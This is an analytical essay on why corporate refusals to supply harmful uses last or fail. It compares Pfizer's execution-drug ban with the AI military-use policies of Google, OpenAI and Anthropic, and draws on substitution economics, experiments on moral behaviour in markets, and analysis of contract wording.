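# What makes corporate refusals to supply harmful uses last or fail

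## What a refusal to supply is, and how one ends

Companies sometimes decline to sell a lawful product for a use they consider harmful. In May 2016 the American drug maker Pfizer announced that it would block the use of its medicines in executions. In 2018 Google pledged not to design or deploy artificial intelligence for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google deleted its pledge in February 2025, while Pfizer has never publicly withdrawn its ban.

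Both decisions were refusals to supply. A refusal to supply is a company's decision not to sell a lawful product or service for a stated use, or to a stated user, because it considers the use harmful. The product or service must be lawful because a company that stops selling what the law forbids is only complying. Most refusals rule out a use but keep the buyer as a customer. Pfizer went on selling the same drugs to hospitals, and Google said in its pledge that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A use restriction is a contract term that lets a customer have the product but forbids certain uses of it.

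Companies can also act together by adopting a voluntary code, a set of joint standards that no law requires. The code becomes a binding agreement only if a signatory can be taken to arbitration or court for breaking it. A temporary moratorium is a refusal that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. The line between temporary and permanent refusals is not always sharp. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the AI company Anthropic refuses to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance, which it says violates fundamental rights, or for autonomous weapons, because it argues that AI is not yet reliable enough. Better AI could remove the objection to weapons.

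A refusal can last without preventing much harm, so durability and effectiveness are separate measures. Durability is how long the refusal stays in force, both as written and in practice. Effectiveness is how much of the harmful use it prevents, allowing for buyers who turn to other suppliers or methods.

Pfizer's ban on selling drugs for lethal injections shows that a company can keep a refusal without stopping the use it objects to. Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* reported at the time that the ban would make executions harder in more than 20 states that used a combination of drugs. But a handful of states used a single drug, usually pentobarbital, which Pfizer does not make. One of them was Texas, which had executed 537 people since 1976, more than any other state, and whose prison department expected no effect. Even in the other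 states, the ban added less than it appeared to. WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* described its immediate impact as limited and noted that Hospira, a manufacturer Pfizer had bought the year before, already had its own ban.

Clear examples of a refusal that worked but did not last are harder to find. The nearest may be Anthropic's ban on political uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman 2024) listed Anthropic among nine start-ups that explicitly prohibited political uses such as campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic later replaced the blanket ban with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters or campaigns, after users told it that the old rule had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. So the ban changed what people did with the product, and it ended partly for that reason.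 The example is imperfect because the complaints were about harmless uses, so they are weak evidence of how much manipulation the ban prevented.

### Contract, reputation and distribution

Three kinds of mechanism can hold a refusal in place.

A contractual refusal is a promise that a court can enforce. Robert Dunham of the Death Penalty Information Center, a nonprofit that monitors capital punishment, told Reuters in a story republished by Scientific American that a distributor that breaks Pfizer's policy can face contractual liability and lose the right to sell any Pfizer medicine. The second penalty probably matters more to a wholesaler. Google's pledge was a blog post, with no other party to hold the company to it. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted in 2018 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not specified how the company would be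 accountable for following its principles.

The reputational kind consists of customers, investors and staff who reward a company for maintaining a refusal or punish it for dropping one. Pressure from staff led to Google's pledge. Google had been developing AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven. Kelleher (2018) recounted in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the programme in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the next month. The pledge followed in June. Reputational pressure can also work against a refusal, as when a victims' rights group that supports the death penalty accused Pfizer of having "caved in to pressure".

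A distributional refusal depends on who physically or technically controls access. Pfizer sells drugs that could be used in executions only to selected buyers who promise not to pass them to prisons for that purpose. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for forbidden uses and close accounts. A company gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

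Pfizer had contracts and control over distribution to back its refusal, while Google had mainly its reputation. This may well be part of why Pfizer's refusal lasted and Google's did not. But the companies also differed in how much the refused business was worth to them and how badly the buyer wanted the product, and two cases are not enough to separate these explanations.

### Five endings

A refusal can come to an end, in its text or in its effect, in five ways:

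1. Open repeal: the company withdraws the line in public. Google removed its vows on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported.
2. Narrowing by redefinition: the company keeps a prohibition but shrinks what it covers. In January 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped "military and warfare" from its forbidden uses and kept "weapons".
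3. Diversion: the product reaches the forbidden user through a third party. States bought execution drugs from redistributors, one of the channels that Pfizer's controls aimed to close, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pfizer Announces Restrictions to Keep States From Using Its Medicines in Executions*.
4. Substitution: the refused buyer gets the same result from another supplier, product or method. States that could not buy from manufacturers turned to compounding pharmacies, which prepare drugs to order from raw ingredients.
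5. Coercion by the refused buyer: in March 2026 the Pentagon answered Anthropic's refusal by designating the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars its products from covered government work.

Repeal and narrowing change the wording of a refusal, while diversion and substitution make it ineffective without changing the wording. In those last two cases, a company can honestly report that its policy has not changed even though the use it objects to continues. Coercion is more a pressure than an outcome, because the company may give in or may hold out while the buyer turns to another supplier.

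Narrowing is the hardest of these to see from outside, as OpenAI's case shows. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared two versions of the company's policy. Until 10 January, OpenAI banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named both weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version told users not to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI made the change as part of a general rewrite, which it said made the page clearer and more readable. A spokesperson later added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the shift to "weapons" would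 still allow OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not directly contribute to developing weapons, narrowly defined. That would cover much of what an army does, including procurement and logistics.

Several of the AI cases are unresolved. A US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic 2–1 in September 2026, a month after another federal judge struck down a parallel designation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has other AI suppliers. Its agreements of 1 May on using AI on classified networks named eight companies, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s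 enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at the end of August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini.

| Company or group | Year begun | What it refused | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug makers other than Pfizer, mostly European at first | About 2011 | Sale of their drugs for executions | All approved makers of potential execution drugs had declared opposition by May 2016; some states use compounding pharmacies |
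| Pfizer | 2016 | Use of its drugs in lethal injections | Never publicly withdrawn; no effect expected in Texas, which uses a drug Pfizer does not make |
| Google | 2018 | AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms | Google deleted the pledge in February 2025 and now supplies AI to the Pentagon |
| OpenAI | By 2023 | "Military and warfare" uses | OpenAI dropped the phrase in January 2024; ChatGPT is on the Pentagon's portal |
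| Anthropic | By 2024 | Political campaigning and lobbying | Anthropic replaced the blanket ban with narrower ones |
| Anthropic | By 2024 | Weapons development and several kinds of surveillance | In force; litigation over the Pentagon's response continues |

### Acceptable use policies

Most of the AI refusals in the table took the form of an acceptable use policy, a published list of uses that a company forbids. Websites, employers and schools have long had such policies, and some public libraries have one for their 3D printers that forbids printing untraceable guns. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

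A list of prohibited uses on a web page binds nobody by itself, so the company has to attach it to a contract or a licence. For individuals, that contract is the terms of service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, included its usage policy, and a person accepted the terms by using the service. Businesses sign a longer contract. In its March 2024 terms for customers using its models through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) incorporated the policy by reference, reserved the right to update it, and required each customer to make reasonable efforts to hold its own users to it. With open-weight models there is often no account or continuing service, and the restrictions are usually in a licence attached to the files.

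How firmly these restrictions bind is disputed. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including people using another firm's product built on them. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue, however, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that terms of service can bind, at most, the parties who deal with the AI company. Someone who copies a model's output from a website has not agreed to any terms. They also doubt that developers hold a copyright in their models, and without one a licence has little legal basis. When they wrote, in December 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its use terms. Almost all makers of open image generators prohibited sexual images of real people made without consent, but none sued when many people made them anyway.

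In practice, companies enforce their acceptable use policies by cutting people off. Anthropic monitors use and may warn a user, slow or limit access, or end it. An acceptable use policy is a contract, but most of its force comes from distribution, because the company runs the servers. The contract still has some force with corporate customers, who Klyman expects will mostly comply even where enforcement is unlikely, because they avoid legal risk.

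The length of a policy is a bad guide to its strength. Klyman counted an average of 24.5 prohibited uses for developers of open-weight models and 20 for developers of closed models, although the open developers have far less power to enforce their policies. One of Klyman's explanations is that developers give up little by prohibiting a use when nobody can enforce the prohibition.

A company's usage policy also may not match its other promises. Only seven of the 30 developers explicitly prohibited weapons-related content in April 2024, and Google was not one of them, though its 2018 pledge was still in force. The two did not contradict each other, because the pledge covered what Google itself would build and deploy, while the policy covered what customers might do with the result. Anyone judging a refusal has to read both documents, and may still miss the most important one, the contract with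 a particular customer, which is rarely public. Anthropic's policy allows it to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and Klyman notes that developers may also negotiate custom contracts with weapons manufacturers.

### The missing cases

All of this rests on a handful of cases that became famous, and some of them nearly stayed unknown. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* reports that OpenAI's change of January 2024 went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept found it. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing its revised principles, did not mention that the company had dropped its list of refused applications. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) established the deletion from screenshots of the earlier page. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants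 Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which describes the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Smaller companies get less of this attention, and some have presumably dropped a refusal without any reporter noticing.

The known cases also leave out quiet refusals, because a firm that turns down a contract and tells nobody leaves no public record, however long it holds out. Omitting the quiet refusals that held makes refusals look more fragile than they are, while omitting the quiet repeals makes them look sturdier. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so the known cases can show how refusals hold or fail, but not how often. Diversion is probably undercounted too, since many of the states that buy from compounding pharmacies have laws against naming them. The states call this secrecy a security precaution, but Dale Baich, a lawyer for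 death row prisoners, argued that its purpose was to keep companies from learning that their products were being misused.

The refusals also differ in age, which makes them harder to compare. Pfizer's ban is ten years old, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public only this year. A recent refusal has had less time to fail, so its survival so far is weak evidence that it will last. The same table drawn up at the end of 2024 would have listed Google's pledge, then in its seventh year, as still in force.

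## Estimating the pressure: what the refusal costs and who else can supply

Before announcing a refusal, a company can estimate whether it will be able to keep refusing and whether doing so will prevent much harm. Its ability to keep refusing depends on its finances and on what the buyer can do to it. The amount of harm prevented depends mostly on the other sellers. Neither estimate will be precise, but the quantities often differ so much that rough figures are enough.

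### Whether the refusal will hold

A company that cares only about money will keep refusing as long as

G > L + P

G, the gain from refusing, is the profit from customers, staff and investors who would leave if the company supplied the harmful use. L is the profit it forgoes on the refused business. P, the expected penalty, is the damage the buyer could do to the company in other ways multiplied by the chance that it does. All three must cover the same period and be measured in profit, not sales, so an order worth $10 million that costs $9 million to fill adds only $1 million to L. G is easy to overestimate because many people who disapprove of a sale will keep buying from the seller.

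Suppose that a drug maker earns $500 million a year in profit from hospitals and $100,000 from prisons that use one of its anaesthetics in executions. (These figures are invented, but a large manufacturer's would be similarly lopsided.) Refusing is more profitable if supplying the prisons would lose the company more than one five-thousandth of its hospital profit, which could happen if it offended a single hospital chain. Even if desperate prisons offered twenty times as much profit, L would be only $2 million, or 0.4% of the hospital profit. P is close to zero as long as the prison department acts alone, since it buys little else from the company. But the state that runs the prisons also pays for medicines in public hospitals, and P would rise if the state threatened to take that business elsewhere.

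Anthropic's position in February 2026 was very different, although the lost sale was small there too. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had demanded that the company let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Kahn (2026) reported in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* that Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract and to label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar every company that did business with the Pentagon from using Anthropic's models.

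The contract was capped at $200 million over two years, so L could not have been more than that, and was probably much less after costs. Investors valued the whole company at $380 billion, roughly what they thought its future profits were worth. The contract's maximum value was about 0.05% of that valuation.

If the label cut Anthropic's value by 5%, the loss would be $19 billion. At a one-in-ten chance, the expected penalty P is $1.9 billion, more than nine times the value of the contract. The threat therefore raised the G that Anthropic needed to justify refusing from at most $200 million to up to $2.1 billion. The 5% and the one in ten are only illustrations, but the penalty still outweighs the contract under large changes to both. A penalty that took just 0.1% off Anthropic's value would have cost more than losing the contract.

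So a company estimating P should ask what else the buyer controls: its other purchases, the licences it grants, the rules it enforces and the firms that depend on it. A defence ministry has substantial leverage through most of these, and a prison department through almost none.

Anthropic refused anyway. Its G may have been unusually large, because researchers who thought OpenAI was giving in to commercial pressure had founded the company, and outside commentators told of by Kahn expected some staff to resign if it yielded. Its managers may also have thought that the threat was a bluff or would fail in court. Or they may simply have been willing to lose money. The inequality leaves out conviction, which can be added as a further term, M, for the amount that owners and managers will sacrifice on principle:

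G + M > L + P

M has limits even at a company with strong principles. In the same week, Anthropic dropped a commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety controls. Its research head, Jared Kaplan, said that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Rivals' actions can therefore weaken a company's willingness to refuse, even when those rivals take no customers from it.

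Announcing a refusal also changes G and P. A company usually loses more goodwill by breaking a public promise than by never making one, so G rises. But a buyer whom the company has defied in public may want to punish it as a warning to others, which raises P too. The inequality also has to hold every year. Google made its 2018 pledge during a staff revolt, when G was at its highest, and dropped it almost seven years later.

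### Whether it will matter

When one seller withdraws, the price tends to rise, which draws in other sellers. Economists who study oil and gas call this leakage. The Ivey Energy Centre explains that when a company permanently leaves oil in the ground, the resulting rise in price makes it worthwhile to extract oil elsewhere, so total extraction falls by less than the amount conserved. The same reasoning gives a first estimate of the effect of any refusal to supply.

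The estimate needs two numbers. The elasticity of demand, e_D, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage by which the remaining sellers increase their output when the price rises by 1%.

Suppose that buyers use Q units in all and one seller withdraws q of them, a small share of the market. The price rises by some fraction x until the shortage disappears. Buyers then want e_D × x × Q fewer units, while the other sellers offer about e_S × x × Q more. Together these two changes have to make up for the units withdrawn:

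q = (e_D + e_S) × x × Q

Solving for the price rise gives x = q / ((e_D + e_S) × Q). Use falls only by the buyers' part of the adjustment, e_D × x × Q, and putting in the value of x gives

fall in use = q × e_D / (e_D + e_S)

If one seller withdraws 100 units from a market of 1,000, and e_D is 0.2 and e_S is 1.8, the price rises by 5%. Buyers give up 10 units and other sellers supply 90 more, so use falls by only 10% of the amount withdrawn. If e_S is also 0.2, because the other sellers find it hard to expand, the price rises by 25% and use falls by 50 units, half the amount withdrawn.

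If the other sellers cannot expand at all, the whole withdrawal lasts. None of it lasts if the buyer will pay any price, so that e_D is zero, and someone can still be induced to sell. This second case is a problem for refusals because a somewhat higher price will not deter an army at war or a state determined to carry out an execution.

A refusal to supply is more effective when demand also falls. Resources for the Future's *For Policies That Target Oil Demand and Supply, You Can Have Your* describes this effect for oil. Limiting supply raises the price and encourages production elsewhere, but cutting demand lowers the price, so doing both keeps leakage down. A drug maker's refusal would likewise have more effect in a state where campaigners were also persuading officials to hold fewer executions.

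The formula can still be badly wrong for the kinds of sale that companies refuse, because it assumes many buyers who respond gradually to a market price. A single large buyer can negotiate, pay a new supplier to enter the market, or change its method. It may also need a fixed amount, so the effect of a refusal is all or nothing. For example, a prison that needs ten doses may have to call off an execution if it can find only nine.

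When there are only a few sellers, the remaining supply depends on the decisions of a few boards, and a smooth curve doesn't describe it. If one willing rival can serve the buyer at the old price, e_S is practically infinite and the refusal prevents nothing. If every rival also refuses, e_S is zero. The refusing company's size matters too. When it holds a share s of the market, the others expand from a smaller base, and the part of the withdrawal that lasts becomes roughly e_D / (e_D + (1 − s) × e_S). With the first pair of elasticities and a company that holds half the market, that is about 18% instead of 10%.

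Few companies will have measured elasticities for their own product, so they have to ask who else could supply it and whether those firms want to. For military AI, the answer has long been discouraging for a company considering refusal. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne 2023) surveyed decision-makers at commercial AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting. By February 2026, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology could name Meta, Google and xAI as willing to accept all lawful uses, and he concluded that Anthropic's bargaining power was limited.

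The formula also ignores differences in quality between the withheld product and its replacement. If the replacement is worse, the buyer may do less with it, and the refusal prevents more harm than the formula implies. But a worse product can also do more harm per use, as when a less accurate targeting system hits the wrong building. Oil economists face a similar problem because some barrels cause more emissions than others. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2024) used data on 586 oil and gas fields to estimate how much of the lost supply other producers would replace and how polluting the replacement would be. A company considering a refusal can at least ask how much its rivals would supply and how harmful their products would be.

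### What people do when someone else would sell

The formula assumes that the other sellers respond only to price, but they may also have scruples. Several laboratory experiments have examined what happens to people's scruples when someone else could act in their place.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports an experiment in which 252 people, mostly students, chose between €10 and the life of a mouse. Anyone who took the money caused a healthy young mouse to be gassed, and the participants had watched a video of the procedure. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, which the participants learned only afterwards.) Among those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without seeing each other's choices. If even one member took the money, all eight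 of the group's mice would die. In these groups 58.6% took it. The difference between the two shares is modest, and the evidence for it is not overwhelming (p = 0.04). But every group had at least one member who took the money, so all the mice in the group condition died, compared with fewer than half when people decided alone.

Falk and colleagues explain the result with a rule in which p is the chance that a person's choice decides the outcome, and c is how bad the person would feel about the deaths, measured in multiples of the pleasure of receiving €10. Someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if c is no greater than 1/p. Such a person refuses when c is above 1 if their choice is certain to be decisive, and when c is above 2 if the chance is 50%. Participants who thought themselves less likely to be decisive did take the money more often. The experimenters estimate that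 about 14% refused whatever they thought the others would do.

The rule also applies to the substitution formula. A seller who cares only about consequences and expects just 10% of a withdrawal to last will refuse only if preventing the whole harm is worth more than ten times the forgone profit.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the participants who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of donating, and 58.3% of those in groups of eight did. In a third condition, group members chose one after another, knowing what earlier members had done, and 72.1% kept the money. About a third of those who chose while the donation was still intact kept the money, compared with about 95% of those who chose after someone had cancelled it.

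Participants who had chosen in sequence then played an unexpected second round in the same order. The share of first movers who took the money rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. Most of those who had declined it in the first round had just seen a later member destroy the donation anyway. If managers react similarly, a refusal that prevents nothing will also be harder to keep, so durability and effectiveness are less independent than their definitions suggest.

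Harmless products can keep their share of a competitive market even when they cost more to make. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up small markets in Zurich with six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. Each seller could offer one unit of either of two products, both worth 50 points to a buyer. One cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, and the other did no harm but cost 10 points to make. Over 24 rounds, the harmless product made up 44% of purchases, with no significant decline, although purely selfish traders would have dealt only in the harmful one. Its price premium rose from 2.7 points in the early rounds to 4.8 in the last ones, so buyers and sellers ended up splitting the extra cost about equally. With eight sellers instead of six, the harmless product's share was 54%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

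The published version of that work, by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), added a Chinese study. Bartling told Le Goff, in *Sustainable Consumption*, that the harmless product's share in that study was only 15–20% but rose to nearly 50% when participants could first discuss what was acceptable. A company that relies on its customers' approval should therefore be careful about using one country's estimate of G in another.

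These markets differed from the group experiments in two ways that favoured restraint. Sellers could offer a harmless version instead of giving up the sale, and nobody could sell more than one unit, so no single trader could take all the business that others turned down. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) tested the second feature in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Five buyers and five sellers traded a good, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The groups made 75.5% of the trades that selfish people would have made when each person could trade only one unit, 78.3% when the limit was three units, and 99% when any trader could serve the whole market.

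With no limit on capacity, 83% of the traders tried to make even the least profitable trades, which gave the buyer and seller only 20 cents to share and still cancelled a full €1.50 donation. Under the one-unit limit, 16% did. Yet participants in all three kinds of market rated the trade about equally inappropriate, so they had not stopped thinking it wrong. Ziegler and colleagues also formed groups only of people with middling moral preferences, and these made 99.8% of the possible trades, so a few ruthless traders were not responsible for the result.

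This result is especially worrying for AI companies, because their market is closer to the one with no limit on capacity. A drug factory has limited capacity and takes time to expand, whereas a software company can serve a customer refused elsewhere as soon as it has the computing power.

It is less clear how much a shared norm can help. An early version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse that someone else would do it when a social norm condemned the act. In the final version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) wrote only that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Ziegler and colleagues' traders ignored a norm against what they were doing, but the norm was mild, since on average they rated the trade "somewhat" inappropriate. A norm may need to be clear and strong to restrain anyone.

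Markets as such do not fully explain this behaviour. Falk and Szech reported in 2013 that people were much more willing to kill a mouse when trading than when deciding alone, but Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment with extra conditions and traced the difference to playing several rounds. The evidence about being replaceable is firmer, because Ziegler and colleagues also changed what traders believed about each other, and traders led to expect more activity from others traded more themselves. Still, the participants were mostly students playing for small sums. Company directors must answer to shareholders and protect the company's reputation, and we cannot tell from these experiments which would matter more to them.

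### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

The experiments describe how people behave but don't establish whether that behavior is right. The argument in its favor is that if a company refuses and a rival supplies the same thing, the victims are no better off, while the company's owners and workers are worse off. On this view, the refusal does only harm, so the company may as well sell.

Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, made a more ambitious version of the argument in October 2016, when members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. He replied that other Western countries would quickly step in as suppliers and would have fewer scruples. On this view, supplying is better than refusing because it keeps out a less scrupulous seller.

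One reply is that the argument would excuse almost anything. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses before it collapsed, said the company would have found somebody else if he had refused. But he added that this did not excuse him, just as a murderer is not excused because another killer was available. People who reason this way think it is wrong to take part in some acts, whatever the consequences. Someone who judges acts only by their results will not be persuaded, and may answer that such a refusal keeps the company from taking part in the harm without helping any victims.

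That person still has to estimate the results correctly. Other suppliers often replace only part of what a company withholds, and when the harm is grave, preventing 10% of it can matter far more than the profit on the sale. Delay also matters, as does a worse substitute if it makes the harmful use less effective. Even on its own terms, the argument excuses a sale only if other suppliers would replace nearly all of it, and the company has a financial incentive to believe they would.

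Acting on the argument that somebody else will supply anyway also helps to make it true. In the mouse experiment, 41% of the people in groups chose to save the mice, and all the mice died. Many of the others would presumably have chosen to save them too if they had been deciding alone. Each person who takes the money because somebody else will makes that true for the rest of the group. A company that supplies on these grounds gives its rivals the same excuse, so its calculation should include the effect on them. This reply is strongest where a few sellers watch each other closely. It is weaker where there are hundreds, because one more refusal will probably change nobody's mind.

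Johnson's version needs a separate answer because it depends on the scrupulous seller restraining the buyer. Sometimes that happens, though Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often excuses. A fair test is whether the seller can name a use that the buyer agreed to give up and that a rival would have allowed. A supplier that has accepted "any lawful purpose" will find it hard to name one.

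## Wording the line: what is forbidden and who decides

A company must word its refusal carefully because the customer's lawyers will look for gaps. The refusal can cover a product, a user or a use, and the limit can be absolute or tied to existing law. The company must also decide who interprets doubtful cases, which exceptions to allow and what happens after a breach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made these choices differently when they supplied AI to the US military.

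A good test of their terms is whether they forbid using an AI model to analyse bulk records, bought by the government, of where Americans' phones have been. The government already buys such records. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, bought access to Americans' GPS coordinates without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. There used to be too much of this data for anyone to read closely, but AI makes that possible. The essay *All Lawful Use* describes how a model could search a large database of messages and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

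Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon also failed over something close to this practice. The blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts* reports that the Pentagon gave way on other wording near the end but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans.

### Naming a product, a user or a use

Withholding a product is the simplest restriction to maintain, because the supplier doesn't have to monitor how the customer uses it. But it rarely suits a product with many uses. Pfizer could not withdraw drugs that hospitals needed, and the same AI model can draft a supply report or sort location records.

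A line that names a user is nearly as easy to check, but somebody else may do the same work. OpenAI partly took this approach when it announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. Its head of national security partnerships had earlier told a colleague that the contract excluded work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs intelligence agencies. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, pointed out that some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work falls under Title 10, which covers military operations, so the agency could still have analysed purchased data.

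Excluding whole agencies closes that gap, though an ordinary military command could presumably buy the same records. It is also unclear how firmly the exclusion binds, since OpenAI reported it as something the Pentagon had "affirmed" and did not quote a clause. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of intelligence analysis for the war with Iran. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

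All three companies relied mainly on lines that name a forbidden use. This kind of line addresses the harm directly, but it requires the most work from the drafter, who has to define the use, and from the supplier, who has to find out whether it is happening.

### Three sets of military terms

None of the three contracts is fully public, and the evidence for each differs in kind. For Anthropic's contract, the evidence is mostly a court's description. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it is undisputed that the company's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The policy was otherwise looser than the commercial one and permitted some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory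 and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that the Pentagon had previously agreed to both prohibitions.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. Such a clause replaces the supplier's own restrictions and lets a government customer use the product for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

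OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February and published some of the clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). These restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) explained that this wording did not prevent the Pentagon from using data bought from brokers. On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that covers such data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language but not yet formally signed it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Biddle in September that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines. The version Biddle obtained predates the amendment, and the government had blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section.

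Google's terms are the least certain. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) confirmed that the company had amended its Pentagon contract in late April but said many details were unclear. The wording comes from the news site The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* repeated it.

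| Term | Anthropic (court's description) | OpenAI (published clauses, as amended) | Google (press reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses outside the policy's restrictions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Not intended for" domestic mass surveillance |
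| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Not intended for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Doubtful cases | No public term | OpenAI controls its safety software; no public term on who interprets the limits | Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions |
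| Breach | No public term | OpenAI says it could terminate | Stated limits may not bind, so crossing them may not be a breach |

OpenAI's public summary of its weapons limit is broader than the clause behind it. One of the company's stated red lines is that its technology will not direct autonomous weapons. The clause only bars the AI from directing them "independently", and only where another rule already requires human control. If Pentagon policy dropped that requirement and no law imposed it, the clause would forbid nothing. OpenAI responds that its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons anyway.

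A term elsewhere in the contract can also weaken a limit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document under which OpenAI would deliver models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was the Pentagon's draft and that OpenAI rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. The agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

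### Fixed limits and limits tied to law

Anthropic's two prohibitions applied whether or not the law allowed the use. OpenAI and Google began by permitting all lawful uses, and OpenAI then set limits that mostly refer to named laws and directives. This difference matters for location data because buying and analysing it appears to be legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy such data and that no law now stops them from using AI to analyse it, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance.

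Google's reported terms would therefore allow it. They include a statement that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance and should not be used for it. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, said that such phrasing only expresses disapproval and that ignoring it would not breach the contract.

Anthropic's terms would forbid the analysis if it counted as mass surveillance. The company evidently thought it did, since it gave government purchases of Americans' movement records as an example in its public statement of 26 February. It argued there that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

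OpenAI's original clauses would probably have allowed the Pentagon to monitor Americans using commercially acquired personal data, which the law does not forbid. The amendment comes much closer to a fixed limit. It states that the Pentagon understands the contract to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Read in the ordinary way, this forbids the practice. *A Tale of Three Contracts* collected first reactions from Carson and Bullock, who both thought the amendment was an improvement.

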